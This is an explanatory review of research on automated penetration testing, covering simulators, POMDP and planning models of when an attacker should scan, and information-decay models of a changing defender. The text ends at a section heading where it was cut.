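# Reconnaissance incentives under partial observability in simulated network attack

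## Simulated network attack and what the attacker cannot see

Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a computer network, made to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. A tester gathers information about the machines on the network, uses a flaw in one of them to get in, and repeats both steps from the new position until they reach the target. The work is slow and few people have the skills, so researchers have spent about two decades trying to automate its decisions. Early attempts used attack graphs, which map every route that known flaws open through a network. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, objects that such a graph requires complete knowledge of every machine, which no real attacker has at the start. An attacker without that knowledge has to spend time gathering information during the attack.

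Most research on the problem uses simulators, which store the network as a table in memory and work out the result of each move by rule. They are far faster than emulators, which run real operating systems on virtual machines and are more faithful. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) provides one of each behind a common interface, so that an agent can train in the simulator and then act in the emulator. Simulators leave out a great deal. The one described in *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) has no defenders, detection, data theft or detail about individual software flaws. The agent still has to decide which machine to look at, which to attack, and in what order.

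### A small network and its target path

*Understanding Scenarios*, a page in the documentation of NASim, the most widely used of these simulators, describes a network of five hosts, or machines, in three subnets. A subnet is a group of hosts that can reach one another directly, and firewalls between subnets let only certain traffic through. The public-facing subnet, called the DMZ (demilitarised zone), has one server and is the only subnet connected to the internet. The user subnet has three user machines, and the sensitive subnet has one server. The attacker earns the main reward, 1,000 points per host, by capturing the two sensitive hosts: the server in the sensitive subnet and the last of the three user machines.

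An attacker that knew all this in advance would touch only three hosts, provided the firewalls let some exploitable service through at each step. It would start with the DMZ server, the only host that faces the internet, and then move to the two sensitive machines. These three hosts are the target path, and scanning or attacking the other two user machines is off-path probing.

An attacker without that knowledge can use four kinds of scan, which reveal information and normally change nothing, and two kinds of attack. The table gives the costs for the example network.

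| Action | What it does | Where it runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service scan | Shows which programs on a host answer requests from other machines | From another machine | 1 |
| Operating-system scan | Shows which operating system a host runs | From another machine | 2 |
| Process scan | Shows which programs run locally on a host | On the host itself | 1 |
| Subnet scan | Shows which other hosts are there | On a host the attacker has entered | 1 |
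| Exploit | Uses a vulnerable service to gain access | From another machine | 1 to 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Uses a vulnerable local program to turn limited access into full control | On the host itself | 1 |

The *Actions* page of NASim's documentation separates remote actions from those that need access on the host itself. The subnet scan, which finds new machines, needs such access, so an attacker has to break into a host before it can see further and cannot do all its reconnaissance first. StochNASim, the extension of NASim presented in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025), is stricter and requires full control of the host from which a subnet scan starts.

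Janisch and colleagues' emulator shows roughly what these moves would be on live machines. A service scan becomes a port scan, which checks a host's numbered network entry points to see which are open. A subnet scan becomes a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range to see which ones answer. A sweep therefore also reaches machines the attacker has no interest in.

Off-path probing also carries a very small penalty in the example. An agent loses 6 points in total for scanning the two bystanders for services and operating system, while the targets are worth 2,000. Doing this every time reduces the main reward by only 0.3%, which gives a training algorithm only a weak signal against it.

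### Acting on a hidden state

The standard description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of seven things, ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, r, b₀⟩:

- S is the set of possible states, here every combination of what the hosts run and which of them the attacker controls.
- A is the set of actions.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
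- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.
- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- b₀ is the initial belief state, the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible states before it has done anything.

Without the hidden state, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the true state at every step. Simon, Libin and Mees found that most research on these simulators had assumed this full visibility, even where the simulator could hide information. The assumption is odd for this subject because an agent that sees everything learns nothing from a scan.

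After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

For each state, the rule multiplies the probability that the agent ended up there by the probability of its observation in that state. It then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new beliefs add up to one. A scan changes nothing on the machine, so the sum reduces to the old belief b(s′), and the update only removes the states that do not fit the observation and rescales the rest.

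*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) works through an example with one target machine. The attacker believes that the machine runs one of two versions of Windows. Under each version, there are four possibilities for a particular port: it is closed, open with no file-sharing server behind it, open with a file-sharing server that is not vulnerable, or open with one that is vulnerable. That makes eight configurations, each with probability 1/8. The attacker then scans the port. The port is open in six of the eight configurations, so the probability of finding it open is 6/8. If it is open, each of those six configurations now has probability (1/8) ÷ (6/8) = 1/6. If it is closed, two configurations remain, each with probability (1/8) ÷ (2/8) = 1/2, and neither is vulnerable.

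An exploit that fits only one of the eight configurations had a 1 in 8 chance of working before the scan. Finding the port open raises that chance to 1 in 6. If an operating-system scan then points to the right version of Windows, three configurations remain and the chance rises to 1 in 3. The value of information is the amount such an improvement adds to the expected reward of the best plan, and a scan is worth making only if this value exceeds the penalty for scanning. Repeating a scan has no value in this model because the configuration does not change and the result would be the same.

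A failed exploit also gives the attacker information. If the attacker skips the scans and tries the exploit, a failure rules out one configuration and leaves seven, each with probability 1/7. This depends on the assumption, which Sarraute and colleagues defend at some length, that the machine's hidden configuration determines whether an exploit works, so trying again gives the same result. Earlier planners had treated success as random. The difference matters for scanning because a scan can reveal a hidden configuration but cannot make a random success more likely. NASim combines the two approaches. It hides configurations, and an exploit against the right configuration may still fail at random (the least reliable one in the example network works 60% of the time).

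### Learning instead of planning

Exact reasoning over beliefs quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. With eight machines, the solver that Sarraute and colleagues used ran out of memory while still reading in the problem. Most later work therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and needs no model of the network. At each step the agent picks an action, and the simulator returns an observation and a reward. An episode is one full run, which ends when the agent has compromised the targets, reaches a step limit or, in some simulators, chooses to stop. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The usual training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization),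 which improves the policy in small steps by limiting how much each update can change it. Simon and colleagues call it "the de facto choice" for penetration testing. A PPO agent does not normally compute a belief state. It uses a running record of its observations, or a neural network with some form of memory, and has to learn what those observations imply.

An extra scan reduces the attacker's return by more than its listed penalty of 1 or 2 points, because it delays every later reward by one step and the discount factor shrinks delayed rewards. Sarraute and colleagues set the factor at 0.95, so 1,000 points twenty steps away count for about 358. At 0.995, the value in most of the NASimJax experiments, they count for about 905. When a 1,000-point target is within immediate reach, a one-step delay reduces its value by 50 points at 0.95 and by 5 at 0.995.

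### Three kinds of ignorance

"Partial observability" covers several different things that an attacker may not know, and they do not give it the same reasons to scan.

The attacker may not know what software a host runs. In Sarraute and colleagues' model, this is the only thing it may not know. It has an up-to-date map of the network, but users may have changed the software on their machines since the last test. On the five-host network, such an attacker has good reason to scan the three hosts on the target path but hardly any reason to interact with the other two. Those two become useful if the planned route fails and the attacker needs another, or if the software on one machine is a clue to the software on its neighbour. The second case is fairly realistic, because administrators tend to set up the machines in a subnet alike, and NASimJax has an option to generate networks that way.

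The attacker may not know which hosts exist. In NASimJax and NASimEmu, its map of the network starts almost blank and fills in as subnet scans succeed, so it has to scan the user subnet to find its target. The scan reveals all three hosts there. If the attacker can recognise the target once it is found, it can go straight to it and leave the other two alone, so its off-path probing ends with the scan.

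The attacker may also not know which hosts are targets. Janisch and colleagues hide both the number and the location of the sensitive hosts because a real attacker would not know them either. In their emulator, the valuable data is a file that any user of a machine can see but only a privileged user can read, so the attacker has to get into a machine before it can tell whether the machine is a target. If the attacker knows that exactly one of the three user machines is a target, but not which one, it is equally likely to enter one, two or three machines. On average it enters two, one of which is off the target path. If it does not know how many targets there are, it has to enter all three to be sure it has found them all, so it attacks both non-target machines as well. Simulators that end the episode when the last target is compromised remove part of this uncertainty, because the attacker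 can infer that a target remains for as long as the episode continues. For that reason, NASimEmu leaves the decision to stop to the agent.

The question is when reducing each kind of ignorance takes an agent off the target path. The five-host example suggests that not knowing the targets is the strongest of the three causes, but it omits other features a designer can add to a simulator, such as a discovery bonus (a reward for each new host found, useful or not) or a rule that an agent must capture one host before attacking the next. Under those rules, an agent may scan widely just because doing so earns more reward, and its behaviour alone will not always show the cause.

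### What broad scanning does to real networks

Scans take time and generate traffic that can reveal an attacker. Sarraute and colleagues use a reward function that penalises both the duration of each action and its risk of detection. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the official US guidance on protecting industrial equipment, includes unusually heavy network traffic among the events that an organisation should know how to recognise.

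Scanning can also make some equipment malfunction. The same guide describes a ping sweep on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller had been on standby, became active and swung through 180 degrees. In another case, a ping sweep meant to inventory a chip factory's network caused a production system to hang, which ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Neither sweep was an attack. Both incidents come from a 2005 Sandia National Laboratories report, but the 2023 guide still advises testing scanning tools on offline equipment before using them in a working plant.

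A network may also contain machines that the tester is not authorised to touch. NIST (2008), the US standards agency, tells organisations to set rules of engagement, meaning detailed guidelines and constraints, before a security test starts. Stouffer and colleagues describe a natural gas utility that hired consultants to test its corporate network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network directly connected to the system controlling the pipelines. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas for four hours. In the simulators, the agent may attack any host, and a sweep of the example network lowers its reward by one point regardless of which machines it scans. Janisch and colleagues mention that a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to catch intruders, can be added to NASimEmu as a host with a negative reward. An out-of-bounds machine could presumably be added the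 same way, although that would penalise the agent for capturing it and not for scanning it.

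## The Core Security model: scanning only when a scan pays for itself

Core Security, a company that sells penetration-testing software, has used automated planning in its product since 2010. Its researchers and their academic partners presented the method and several more ambitious versions between 2010 and 2012, and posted the papers online in 2013. In the later versions, the attacker is uncertain only about software, so that uncertainty is its only reason to scan.

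### Scanning first, planning afterwards

*Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) describes the original planner. It is a classical planner, which starts from a complete description of the situation, assumes that every action works, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. An exploit is an action whose preconditions are that the attacker already controls a machine that can connect to the target and that the target runs a particular operating system and service. Each exploit needs a separate action for each operating system it supports, so almost 300 exploits became about 1,800 actions. The planner looks for the plan with the shortest total running time.

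Planning requires knowing beforehand what every machine runs. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues assumed that the tester had finished gathering this information before planning began, and the commercial product met that assumption by running comprehensive scans first. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, points out that when there is a single target, the best plan is the shortest path to it through a graph whose edges are exploits, so the plan touches only the machines on that path. The scanning beforehand is broad whatever the target is, because a fixed procedure requires it.

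Sarraute and colleagues objected to this arrangement because scanning everything uses a lot of resources and still leaves some uncertainty, since scans are imperfect. The product handled that uncertainty by picking the most plausible configuration for each machine and planning as if it were correct.

*An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) replaced this certainty with a probability of success for each exploit. It proved that an attacker with several independent exploits for the same machine should try them in order of cost divided by probability of success, lowest first. An exploit that takes 10 seconds and works half the time (10 ÷ 0.5 = 20) should come before one that takes 4 seconds and works one time in ten (4 ÷ 0.1 = 40). The algorithm could plan attacks on networks of up to 1,000 hosts, but it chooses only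 among exploits and needs the same extensive scanning beforehand to supply realistic probabilities.

### Rewards, costs and giving up

In 2011 Sarraute and colleagues moved scanning into the attack itself by treating the whole problem as a POMDP. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, their 2012 conference paper, refined the model and found a way to apply it to large networks. The reward for an action a that takes the network from state s to state s′ has three parts:

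r(s, a, s′) = r_value(s, a, s′) + r_time(a) + r_detect(a)

The agent receives r_value, the value of a machine, only when an exploit captures that machine. The other two parts of the reward are zero or negative. One penalizes the time an action takes, and the other penalizes the risk that someone notices it. The model has no event in which a defender catches the attacker, so only the risk penalty makes the agent cautious. It is separate from the time penalty because a quick action can be conspicuous and a slow one discreet.

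A scan captures nothing, and the model includes no reward for gaining information, so the only benefit to weigh against a scan's cost is its value of information.

The agent can also choose a terminate action at any point, which ends the attack and earns nothing. Terminating is the best choice once every other action is expected to lower the total reward. The 2012 paper adds up rewards without discounting, so a delay matters only through the time penalty.

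The designer sets the reward for capturing each machine, and this choice strongly affects how far the agent moves through the network. In 2011 the authors proposed a fixed reward for every captured machine, reasoning that a typical test aims to control as many machines as possible. That reward gives the agent a reason to capture every machine, even if it already knows exactly what each one runs. In the main 2012 experiment, only two machines carry a reward.

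The initial belief comes from the previous test. Companies repeat these tests, about once a month where security matters, and the model assumes that the last one established exactly what every machine ran. Since then users may have updated their software. Each day, a program may stay as it is, move to the next version or jump to the latest one. If v₀ lists the probabilities of a program's versions at the last test, and the matrix U holds the daily probabilities of moving from one version to another, the belief after T days is

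v_T = U^T × v₀

where U^T means applying U once for each day. The 2012 version also rules out combinations of programs that could not run together. Sarraute and colleagues estimated the daily probabilities by hand in 2011, and in 2012 they still called their approximation of software updates the main weakness of their test.

In this model, the attacker's uncertainty rises at first, as more versions become possible, and then falls because most programs have reached the latest version. A machine that nobody has tested for years is almost certainly up to date, so the attacker would learn little from scanning it.

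### One host and two exploits

The 2012 paper gives a small example. The attacker controls one machine and wants another in the same subnet, worth 100. It has two exploits, one against an antivirus program and one against a systems-management program. Neither works if data execution prevention (DEP), a protection built into the operating system, is enabled on the target. Each action reduces the attacker's reward by 10, and the example includes no penalty for the risk of detection.

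Each of the two programs may be absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable, and DEP may be on or off, which makes eighteen combinations. The model adds one state for a captured machine and one for an attack that has ended, for a total of twenty. At the last test, thirty days ago, both programs were vulnerable and DEP was off. The update model now gives a probability of more than 70% that DEP is on.

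Suppose the agent has found the antivirus program's port open. The exploit against the management program then has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and it is worth trying. But if the agent has already tried the antivirus exploit and it failed, the most likely explanation is that DEP is on, which would also stop the management exploit. That exploit's chance of working drops to about 5%, and its expected value to 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5. Terminating is worth 0, so the agent gives up on this machine.

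An agent that treated the two exploits as independent would still rely on the 20% estimate after the failure and would make an attempt that loses 5 on average. An agent that updates its belief state after the failure avoids that attempt without needing a scan.

In an example from the 2011 paper, the POMDP agent has four exploits for one machine, each for a different service. Two of them attack web servers and need the same port, and the machine probably runs Windows. The older method would scan all the common ports, identify the operating system and then attack. The POMDP agent checks only the web port. If it is open, the agent launches the Windows exploit without first identifying the operating system, because Windows is already the best guess and confirming it is not worth the effort. If that fails, it tries the other web exploit without another scan, and only then checks a different port.

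### When a perfect scan pays

Neither paper gives a general rule for when a scan is worth its cost, but a simplified case is easy to work out. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from Sarraute and colleagues. Suppose that an exploit has a chance p of working, costs c and earns R if it succeeds. A perfect scan, at cost s, would show for certain whether the exploit will work. The agent has three options:

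- Give up, which is worth 0.
- Try the exploit without scanning, which is worth pR − c.
- Scan, and use the exploit only if it will work, which is worth p(R − c) − s.

Scanning beats giving up if the scan's cost, s, is less than p(R − c), the expected profit from attacking only when the exploit will work. It beats trying the exploit blind if s is less than (1 − p)c, the expected cost of the failed attempt that the scan prevents. Scanning is the best choice only if s is below both limits. The figures below use R = 100 and c = 10, as in the one-host example.

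| Chance that the exploit works | Best value without a scan | Value with a free perfect scan | Most that the scan is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 (give up) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0 (give up) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0 (either choice) | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | 10 (attack) | 18 | 8 |
| 50% | 40 (attack) | 45 | 5 |
| 90% | 80 (attack) | 81 | 1 |

In the one-host example, the limits are 8 at 20% and 4.5 at 5%, so a scan that costs 1 is worth running in both cases, while one that costs 10 is worth running in neither. The scan's value peaks at 9, where the agent is indifferent between attacking and giving up, and is low at both ends of the table, where the agent already has a good idea of what to do. The value never reaches 10, the cost of the exploit, however large the reward. If a scan informs only that exploit and costs as much, the agent could learn the same thing at the same cost by trying the exploit.

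Lowering the cost of a scan matters most for hosts that are unlikely to be vulnerable. Without a scan, a host is worth attacking only if the exploit has more than a 10% chance of working. With a perfect scan that costs 1, a host is worth scanning whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 90. Take twenty hosts, each worth 100 and each with a 5% chance of being vulnerable. If a scan costs 10, the agent leaves all twenty alone. If it costs 1, the agent is just as uncertain but scans all twenty, finding one vulnerable host and gaining 70 points on average.

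A larger reward makes more low-probability targets worth scanning, because p(R − c) grows with R. For a host that the agent would attack even without a scan, the limit is (1 − p)c, which does not depend on R.

Real scans are imperfect because an open port shows only that an exploit might work, although a closed port rules it out. If the port is open with probability q, the two limits become pR − qc and (1 − q)c. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.2, the scan is worth at most 4, half as much as a perfect one. With p = 0.05, it is worth nothing, because the agent would give up whatever the scan showed. Even an open port would raise the exploit's chance of success only to about 8%, which is too low to justify an attack.

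Scans are more valuable than this in the full model, partly because one scan can inform several exploits. If two exploits need the same port and the agent would otherwise try both, finding the port closed saves two failed attempts, and the limit doubles to 2(1 − q)c. A port scan as expensive as an exploit is then worth running if the port is more likely closed than open, which helps to explain why the agent in the four-exploit example starts with the port that two of its exploits share. A scan can also make a later failure more informative, because a failed exploit is stronger evidence of DEP when the port is known to be open. Finally, some exploits crash the machine when they fail, so a scan that prevents a crash preserves the agent's remaining chances of capturing the machine.

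### From one host to a network

Solving the POMDP for a whole network at once is feasible only for a handful of machines. Sarraute and colleagues therefore broke the problem into four levels:

1. The network becomes a tree of components. A component is usually a single subnet, but it can be a small cluster of subnets with more than one route between them. The algorithm starts with the components farthest from the attacker and works back.
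2. Within a cluster, the algorithm compares the possible routes to each valuable subnet and keeps the best one. It counts each reward only once.
3. Within a subnet, it considers each machine as the first one to attack through the firewall, and picks the one with the highest expected value.
4. For each single machine, it builds a small POMDP like the one-host example and solves it with standard software. It stores the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

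The algorithm works through this structure from the targets back towards the attacker. Once it has calculated what a component is worth, it adds that amount to the reward for breaking into the subnet in front of that component. The authors call this a pivoting reward. Suppose that everything behind a gateway machine is worth 60 on average to an attacker who controls the gateway. Taking control of the gateway then earns a pivoting reward of 60, even if the machine holds no data. If an exploit against the gateway costs 10 and has an even chance of working, a perfect scan of the gateway is worth up to 5.

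A machine with no reward of its own and nothing useful behind it is worth 0, so the agent terminates that part of the attack at once without scanning. It does this even when it is uncertain about the machine's software, because nothing a scan could reveal would make the machine worth attacking. In the five-host network, the public-facing server would inherit value from both targets, and the two other user machines would normally have no value.

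One of those user machines could still be worth attacking if it offered an easier way through the firewall than the target beside it. The agent would then have a reason to leave the path it would take with full knowledge. In principle it could also turn to a neighbour after a failed attack, but the decomposition largely excludes this because it commits to one entry machine per subnet. The authors note that switching between machines during the attack may be better. The agent also cannot infer one machine's software from another's, because the model assumes that each machine receives its updates independently. The 2011 paper mentions such inference as a possible extension. The decomposed agent therefore probably does less off-path probing than a perfect planner would on a realistic network.

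The test network had a layout that Core Security used for its own industrial testing, with an exposed area, a sensitive area and a user area separated by firewalls. One machine in the sensitive area was worth 9,000 and one deep in the user area was worth 5,000. Exploits and port scans cost 10 each and identifying an operating system cost 50, all estimates based on the company's experience. The network had last been tested fifty days earlier. At these values, an exploit against the 9,000-point machine is worth trying if it has more than about a 1 in 900 chance of success. Ignoring crashes, identifying the operating system is worthwhile only if it saves the agent more than five exploits or port scans on average.

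On networks small enough to solve as a single POMDP, the decomposed attack earned 1.96% less on average than the full solution. The largest loss was 14.1%, with six machines and seven exploits. Each figure comes from 2,000 simulated attacks. The noise is nearly as large as the average loss, since with one machine the decomposition earned 1.14% more than the full solution it approximates. Still, the loss grew steadily with network size, reaching an average of 4.37% at six machines. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the algorithm always finished in under 37 seconds, but the loss could not be measured because the full problem was too large to solve. The 1.96% average is therefore weak evidence about the loss on the networks for which the method was designed.

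The experiments also leave out the most relevant comparison, a test against Core Security's existing approach of extensive scans followed by a classical plan. Sarraute and colleagues wanted to replace exhaustive scanning, but they compared their method only with a slower version of itself and left that test as their next step. The papers report rewards and running times but not how many machines or ports the agent scanned, so the case that it scans selectively rests on the reward rule and a few worked examples. That case is strong within the model, but how much scanning the method would avoid on a real network remains unknown.

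The model's other large limitation is that it assumes the attacker knows the network's layout. The authors thought this safe because new machines and connections are rare and easy to register. That is reasonable for a company testing its own network, but an outside attacker doesn't know the layout. The model has no action for finding new machines, so it can't be used to work out how much an outside attacker should explore.

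### What followed

In 2015 Hoffmann, who co-wrote the POMDP papers, classified the existing models by two properties. The first is how general the actions are. In the simplest models each action captures one more machine. In broader ones the attacker can also collect other assets, such as passwords, and in the most general ones it can lose what it has gained. The second property is what the attacker is uncertain about, which can be nothing, the outcomes of its actions, or the state of the network. A scan can be useful only in the last case. Hoffmann adds that an agent facing random outcomes could eventually break into any machine by repeating the same exploit, so the designer has to forbid second attempts.

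He named one of the resulting problems the Canadian Hacker Problem, after the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver crosses a map where some roads may be blocked. The hacker finds out that a route is blocked only by trying an exploit, but keeps every machine captured so far and never has to backtrack. A detour therefore takes less effort for the hacker than for the driver, which makes alternative routes more attractive after a failure.

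Hoffmann called the question of where the POMDP's initial belief should come from "wide open" and doubted that users could set the rewards sensibly, although the result depends heavily on them. He thought it more natural to give the attacker a fixed budget and maximise its chance of reaching the target. That objective would discourage broad scanning only when the budget is tight, because an attacker with budget to spare loses nothing by making useless scans.

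*Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) removed probabilities and rewards. In contingent planning, the attacker has a list of possible configurations but doesn't know which are more likely. Its plan is a tree that branches on what it observes. It may use an exploit only after it has confirmed that the target runs the right operating system and software. The attacker must therefore scan before attacking, whether or not the scan is worthwhile.

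The attacker is also much more persistent. It can give up only when it can prove that no route to the target remains. In Sarraute and colleagues' one-host example, the POMDP agent gives up rather than take a 5% chance, whereas a contingent planner would have to take even a one-in-a-million chance. The planner starts by finding the shortest route that might still be open, without scanning widely first, and concentrates on the first machine along it. It looks for another route only when every exploit against that machine has failed, so how much of the network it probes depends on how often its attacks fail.

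This approach could handle much larger problems. Shmaryahu and colleagues built models from scans of two real organisations and produced complete plans for 35 hosts in 116 seconds and for 95 hosts in just under an hour. On networks of two or three machines, where they could also solve the POMDP, the contingent plans earned 7% to 20% less reward than the POMDP solutions. In one three-machine case, solving the POMDP took almost an hour, while the contingent planner took a fifth of a second. They attributed the lower rewards partly to their planner ignoring costs and probabilities. They also considered the rewards used in the comparison the weakest part of their modelling. An attacker lost 1,000 points for stopping while the target was still reachable, which favours a planner that never stops early.

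Explicit models of uncertainty are difficult to scale, and this still influences the field. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) cites this difficulty in presenting a system that returns to classical planning and uses a language model to work out the effects of actions during the test.

The contingent planners kept the assumption of a known layout. In an earlier workshop version, *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues wrote that this assumption would be easy to drop by adding a scan that shows a captured machine's neighbours. But they expected the planning to suffer, because an attacker who knows nothing about the layout has to "blindly tread into the network". Both the shortest-route rule and the pivoting reward need a map that shows where the targets are. Without one, the planner cannot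 identify which machines are off the path or pass a target's value back to the machines that lead to it.

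## A defender who changes the network: knowledge that goes out of date

Sarraute and colleagues' attacker starts with old information about the network, but nothing changes once the attack has begun, so it never has a reason to scan the same port twice. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker faces three sources of uncertainty:

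- It does not know how the machines are configured.
- Its tools are unreliable, so an attack may fail even when the conditions for it are right.
- A defender may change the network while the attack is under way.

Earlier POMDP planners could handle hidden configurations and unreliable tools. Game theorists had modelled the defender, but not together with both of these problems.

### A defender reduced to one number

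The full version of this problem is a game in which the attacker and the defender each see only part of the network and plan against each other. Such games are even harder to solve than POMDPs, and the simplified versions require the attacker to know how the defender behaves. Schwartz and colleagues observe that the attacker learns about the defender only by noticing changes in the network. From the attacker's side, the defender therefore either analyses the network, which changes nothing, or intervenes, which may change it.

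The model represents only how often the defender changes the network. The information decay factor, d, is the probability that the defender changes a given property of the network in a given step. A property might be whether a port is open or which operating system a machine runs. Every property has the same d and changes independently of the others. Each value lasts 1/d steps on average, or twenty steps when d is 0.05.

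The attacker builds d into its beliefs. If an accurate scan shows that a port is open, the attacker is certain of it. If it then spends a step on something else, its belief that the port is open falls to 1 − d, and it keeps falling until the attacker looks again. The paper states the rule for a property Sⱼ as follows:

T_d(S′ⱼ = s′ⱼ | Sⱼ = sⱼ, a) = d × 1/(|S′ⱼ| − 1) if s′ⱼ ≠ sⱼ, and 1 − d otherwise

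Here sⱼ is the property's current value, s′ⱼ is its value one step later, a is the attacker's action, and |S′ⱼ| is the number of values the property can take. With three possible operating systems and d = 0.1, a machine that runs Linux now has a 90% chance of running Linux at the next step and a 5% chance of running each of the other two.

The rule covers only properties that the attacker's current action neither observes nor alters, because the model assumes that the defender cannot change a property in the same step that the attacker observes or alters it. A scan's result is therefore still current if the attack follows immediately. If the attacker identifies the operating system, then checks a port, then attacks, its knowledge of the port is current but its knowledge of the operating system is one step old.

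*Information Decay + POMDP*, the slides for a conference talk by Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, describes d as the chance that the defender mitigates the attacker's action. In the formula, however, a property with two values flips in either direction with the same probability, so the defender is as likely to open a closed port as to close an open one. The rate also stays the same whatever the attacker does, so a noisy scan does not provoke a faster response. The only drawbacks of scanning again are the scan's listed penalty and the delay.

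### When a second scan pays

To keep the arithmetic simple, this illustrative example, which is not from the paper, includes only changes that hurt the attacker. An attacker has seen a vulnerable service on a host. The service disappears with probability d at each step and does not return, so after t steps the attacker believes it is still there with probability (1 − d)^t. As in the earlier one-host example, trying an exploit subtracts 10 from the attacker's reward and success adds 100. Here the exploit succeeds whenever the service is present.

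The two limits on the cost of a first scan apply again, with (1 − d)^t as the exploit's chance of working. A second scan is worth its cost s only if s is below both:

- 10 × (1 − (1 − d)^t) (the failed attempts it prevents)
- 90 × (1 − d)^t (the profit still to be had)

The first limit rises as the information ages. Solving it for t shows that the second scan becomes worthwhile when t > ln(1 − s/10) ÷ ln(1 − d). For d = 0.05 and s = 1, this threshold is 2.05, so the scan is first worthwhile after three steps. After two steps, the attacker's belief that the service is still there is 90.25%, and a scan would save only 0.975 on average. After three steps, the belief is 85.7% and the saving is 1.43. The second limit drops below 1 after 88 steps. By then the service has almost certainly gone, and the attacker should give up without scanning.

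| Chance of disappearing per step (d) | Belief after 10 steps | When a scan costing 1 pays | When a scan costing 5 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | Steps 11 to 447 | Steps 69 to 287 |
| 0.05 | 60% | Steps 3 to 87 | Steps 14 to 56 |
| 0.2 | 11% | Steps 1 to 20 | Steps 4 to 12 |

As with a first scan, one that costs as much as the exploit never pays, however old the information is.

Under the paper's rule, the service can also come back. The belief is then ½ + ½(1 − 2d)^t, which for small d falls towards one half instead of zero. With d = 0.05, a scan with a penalty of 1 still first becomes worthwhile after three steps, but it then stays worthwhile however long the attacker waits. More importantly, a port that the attacker has found closed, which would be of no further use in an unchanging network, now has a 5% chance of being open one step later. Checking it again is worth up to 4.5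 to an attacker that would otherwise give up, so the attacker may have good reason to check the same closed port repeatedly.

### Experiments on one machine and on two

Schwartz and colleagues tested the idea on two small problems. The first is Sarraute and colleagues' single-host problem with a defender added. The attacker begins with no knowledge of the machine's configuration. The reward for taking control is 9,000, and the action costs match those in Sarraute and colleagues' experiments. An exploit always works if the operating system and port are right, so this problem leaves out unreliable tools. The defender randomly opens or closes a port, changes the operating system or does nothing. No real administrator behaves like this, and some of the defender's moves help the attacker.

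The second problem comes from *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002), which models an attack on a small office network as a game between an attacker and an administrator. The attacker wants data from a private workstation and needs at least five steps to get it, starting at the public web server. In the paper's version, breaking into the server and installing a program there that records passwords each work half the time, and taking over the workstation works 90% of the time. The administrator can undo some of these steps, for example by removing an account the attacker has taken over.

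Schwartz and colleagues hid the state of this game from the attacker, which has no separate scan action and learns only whether its latest action succeeded. The knowledge that goes out of date is about the attacker's own progress, such as whether it still controls the server. They tested the attacker with no defender, with a random defender, and with one that plans its moves using monitoring that is right 90% of the time.

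They compared four attackers:

- D-PenTesting plans with a fixed value of d.
- LD-PenTesting treats d as one more hidden fact and infers it during the attack. With d split into steps of 0.1, this makes the problem ten times larger, raising the number of states from 3,072 to 30,720 for the single host and from 128 to 1,280 for the office network.
- The baseline is Sarraute and colleagues' approach, which amounts to setting d to zero.
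- The "oracle" sees the defender's next move and has planned against the planning defender. It took part only in the second problem.

SARSOP, a standard approximate solver, computed each attacker's policy with a time limit of one hour and a discount factor of 0.95. Each test consisted of 1,000 simulated attacks of at most 100 steps, and the attacker moved first in every step.

Both attackers that allowed for decay clearly outperformed the baseline whenever there was a defender. Without a defender, they did about as well as the baseline, except that LD-PenTesting earned slightly less on the office network. Against the planning defender, both reached the data in every simulation, but the oracle earned more. Against the random defender, the oracle earned less than both because it had planned for a different opponent.

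Returns were roughly constant for values of d between 0.05 and 0.45, so the attacker benefits from expecting the network to change but doesn't need to know how fast. Against the random defender, the best value was 0.05 on the single host and 0.2 on the office network. Against the planning defender, it was 0.45.

When d was 0.5 or higher, returns fell because the attacker repeated many actions unnecessarily. On the single host, at 0.7 and above, it sometimes kept repeating the same few actions and never captured machines that were not vulnerable to them. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. The formula may explain why the problem starts at 0.5. At that value, knowledge of whether a port is open becomes useless after one step, and above it the attacker expects the port to change more often than not. LD-PenTesting also repeated more actions when there was no defender,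 since it could never be sure that d was zero. On the office network without a defender, D-PenTesting still reached the data every time at every value of d, so the repetition lowered its reward but not its success rate.

### Scanning again or scanning more hosts

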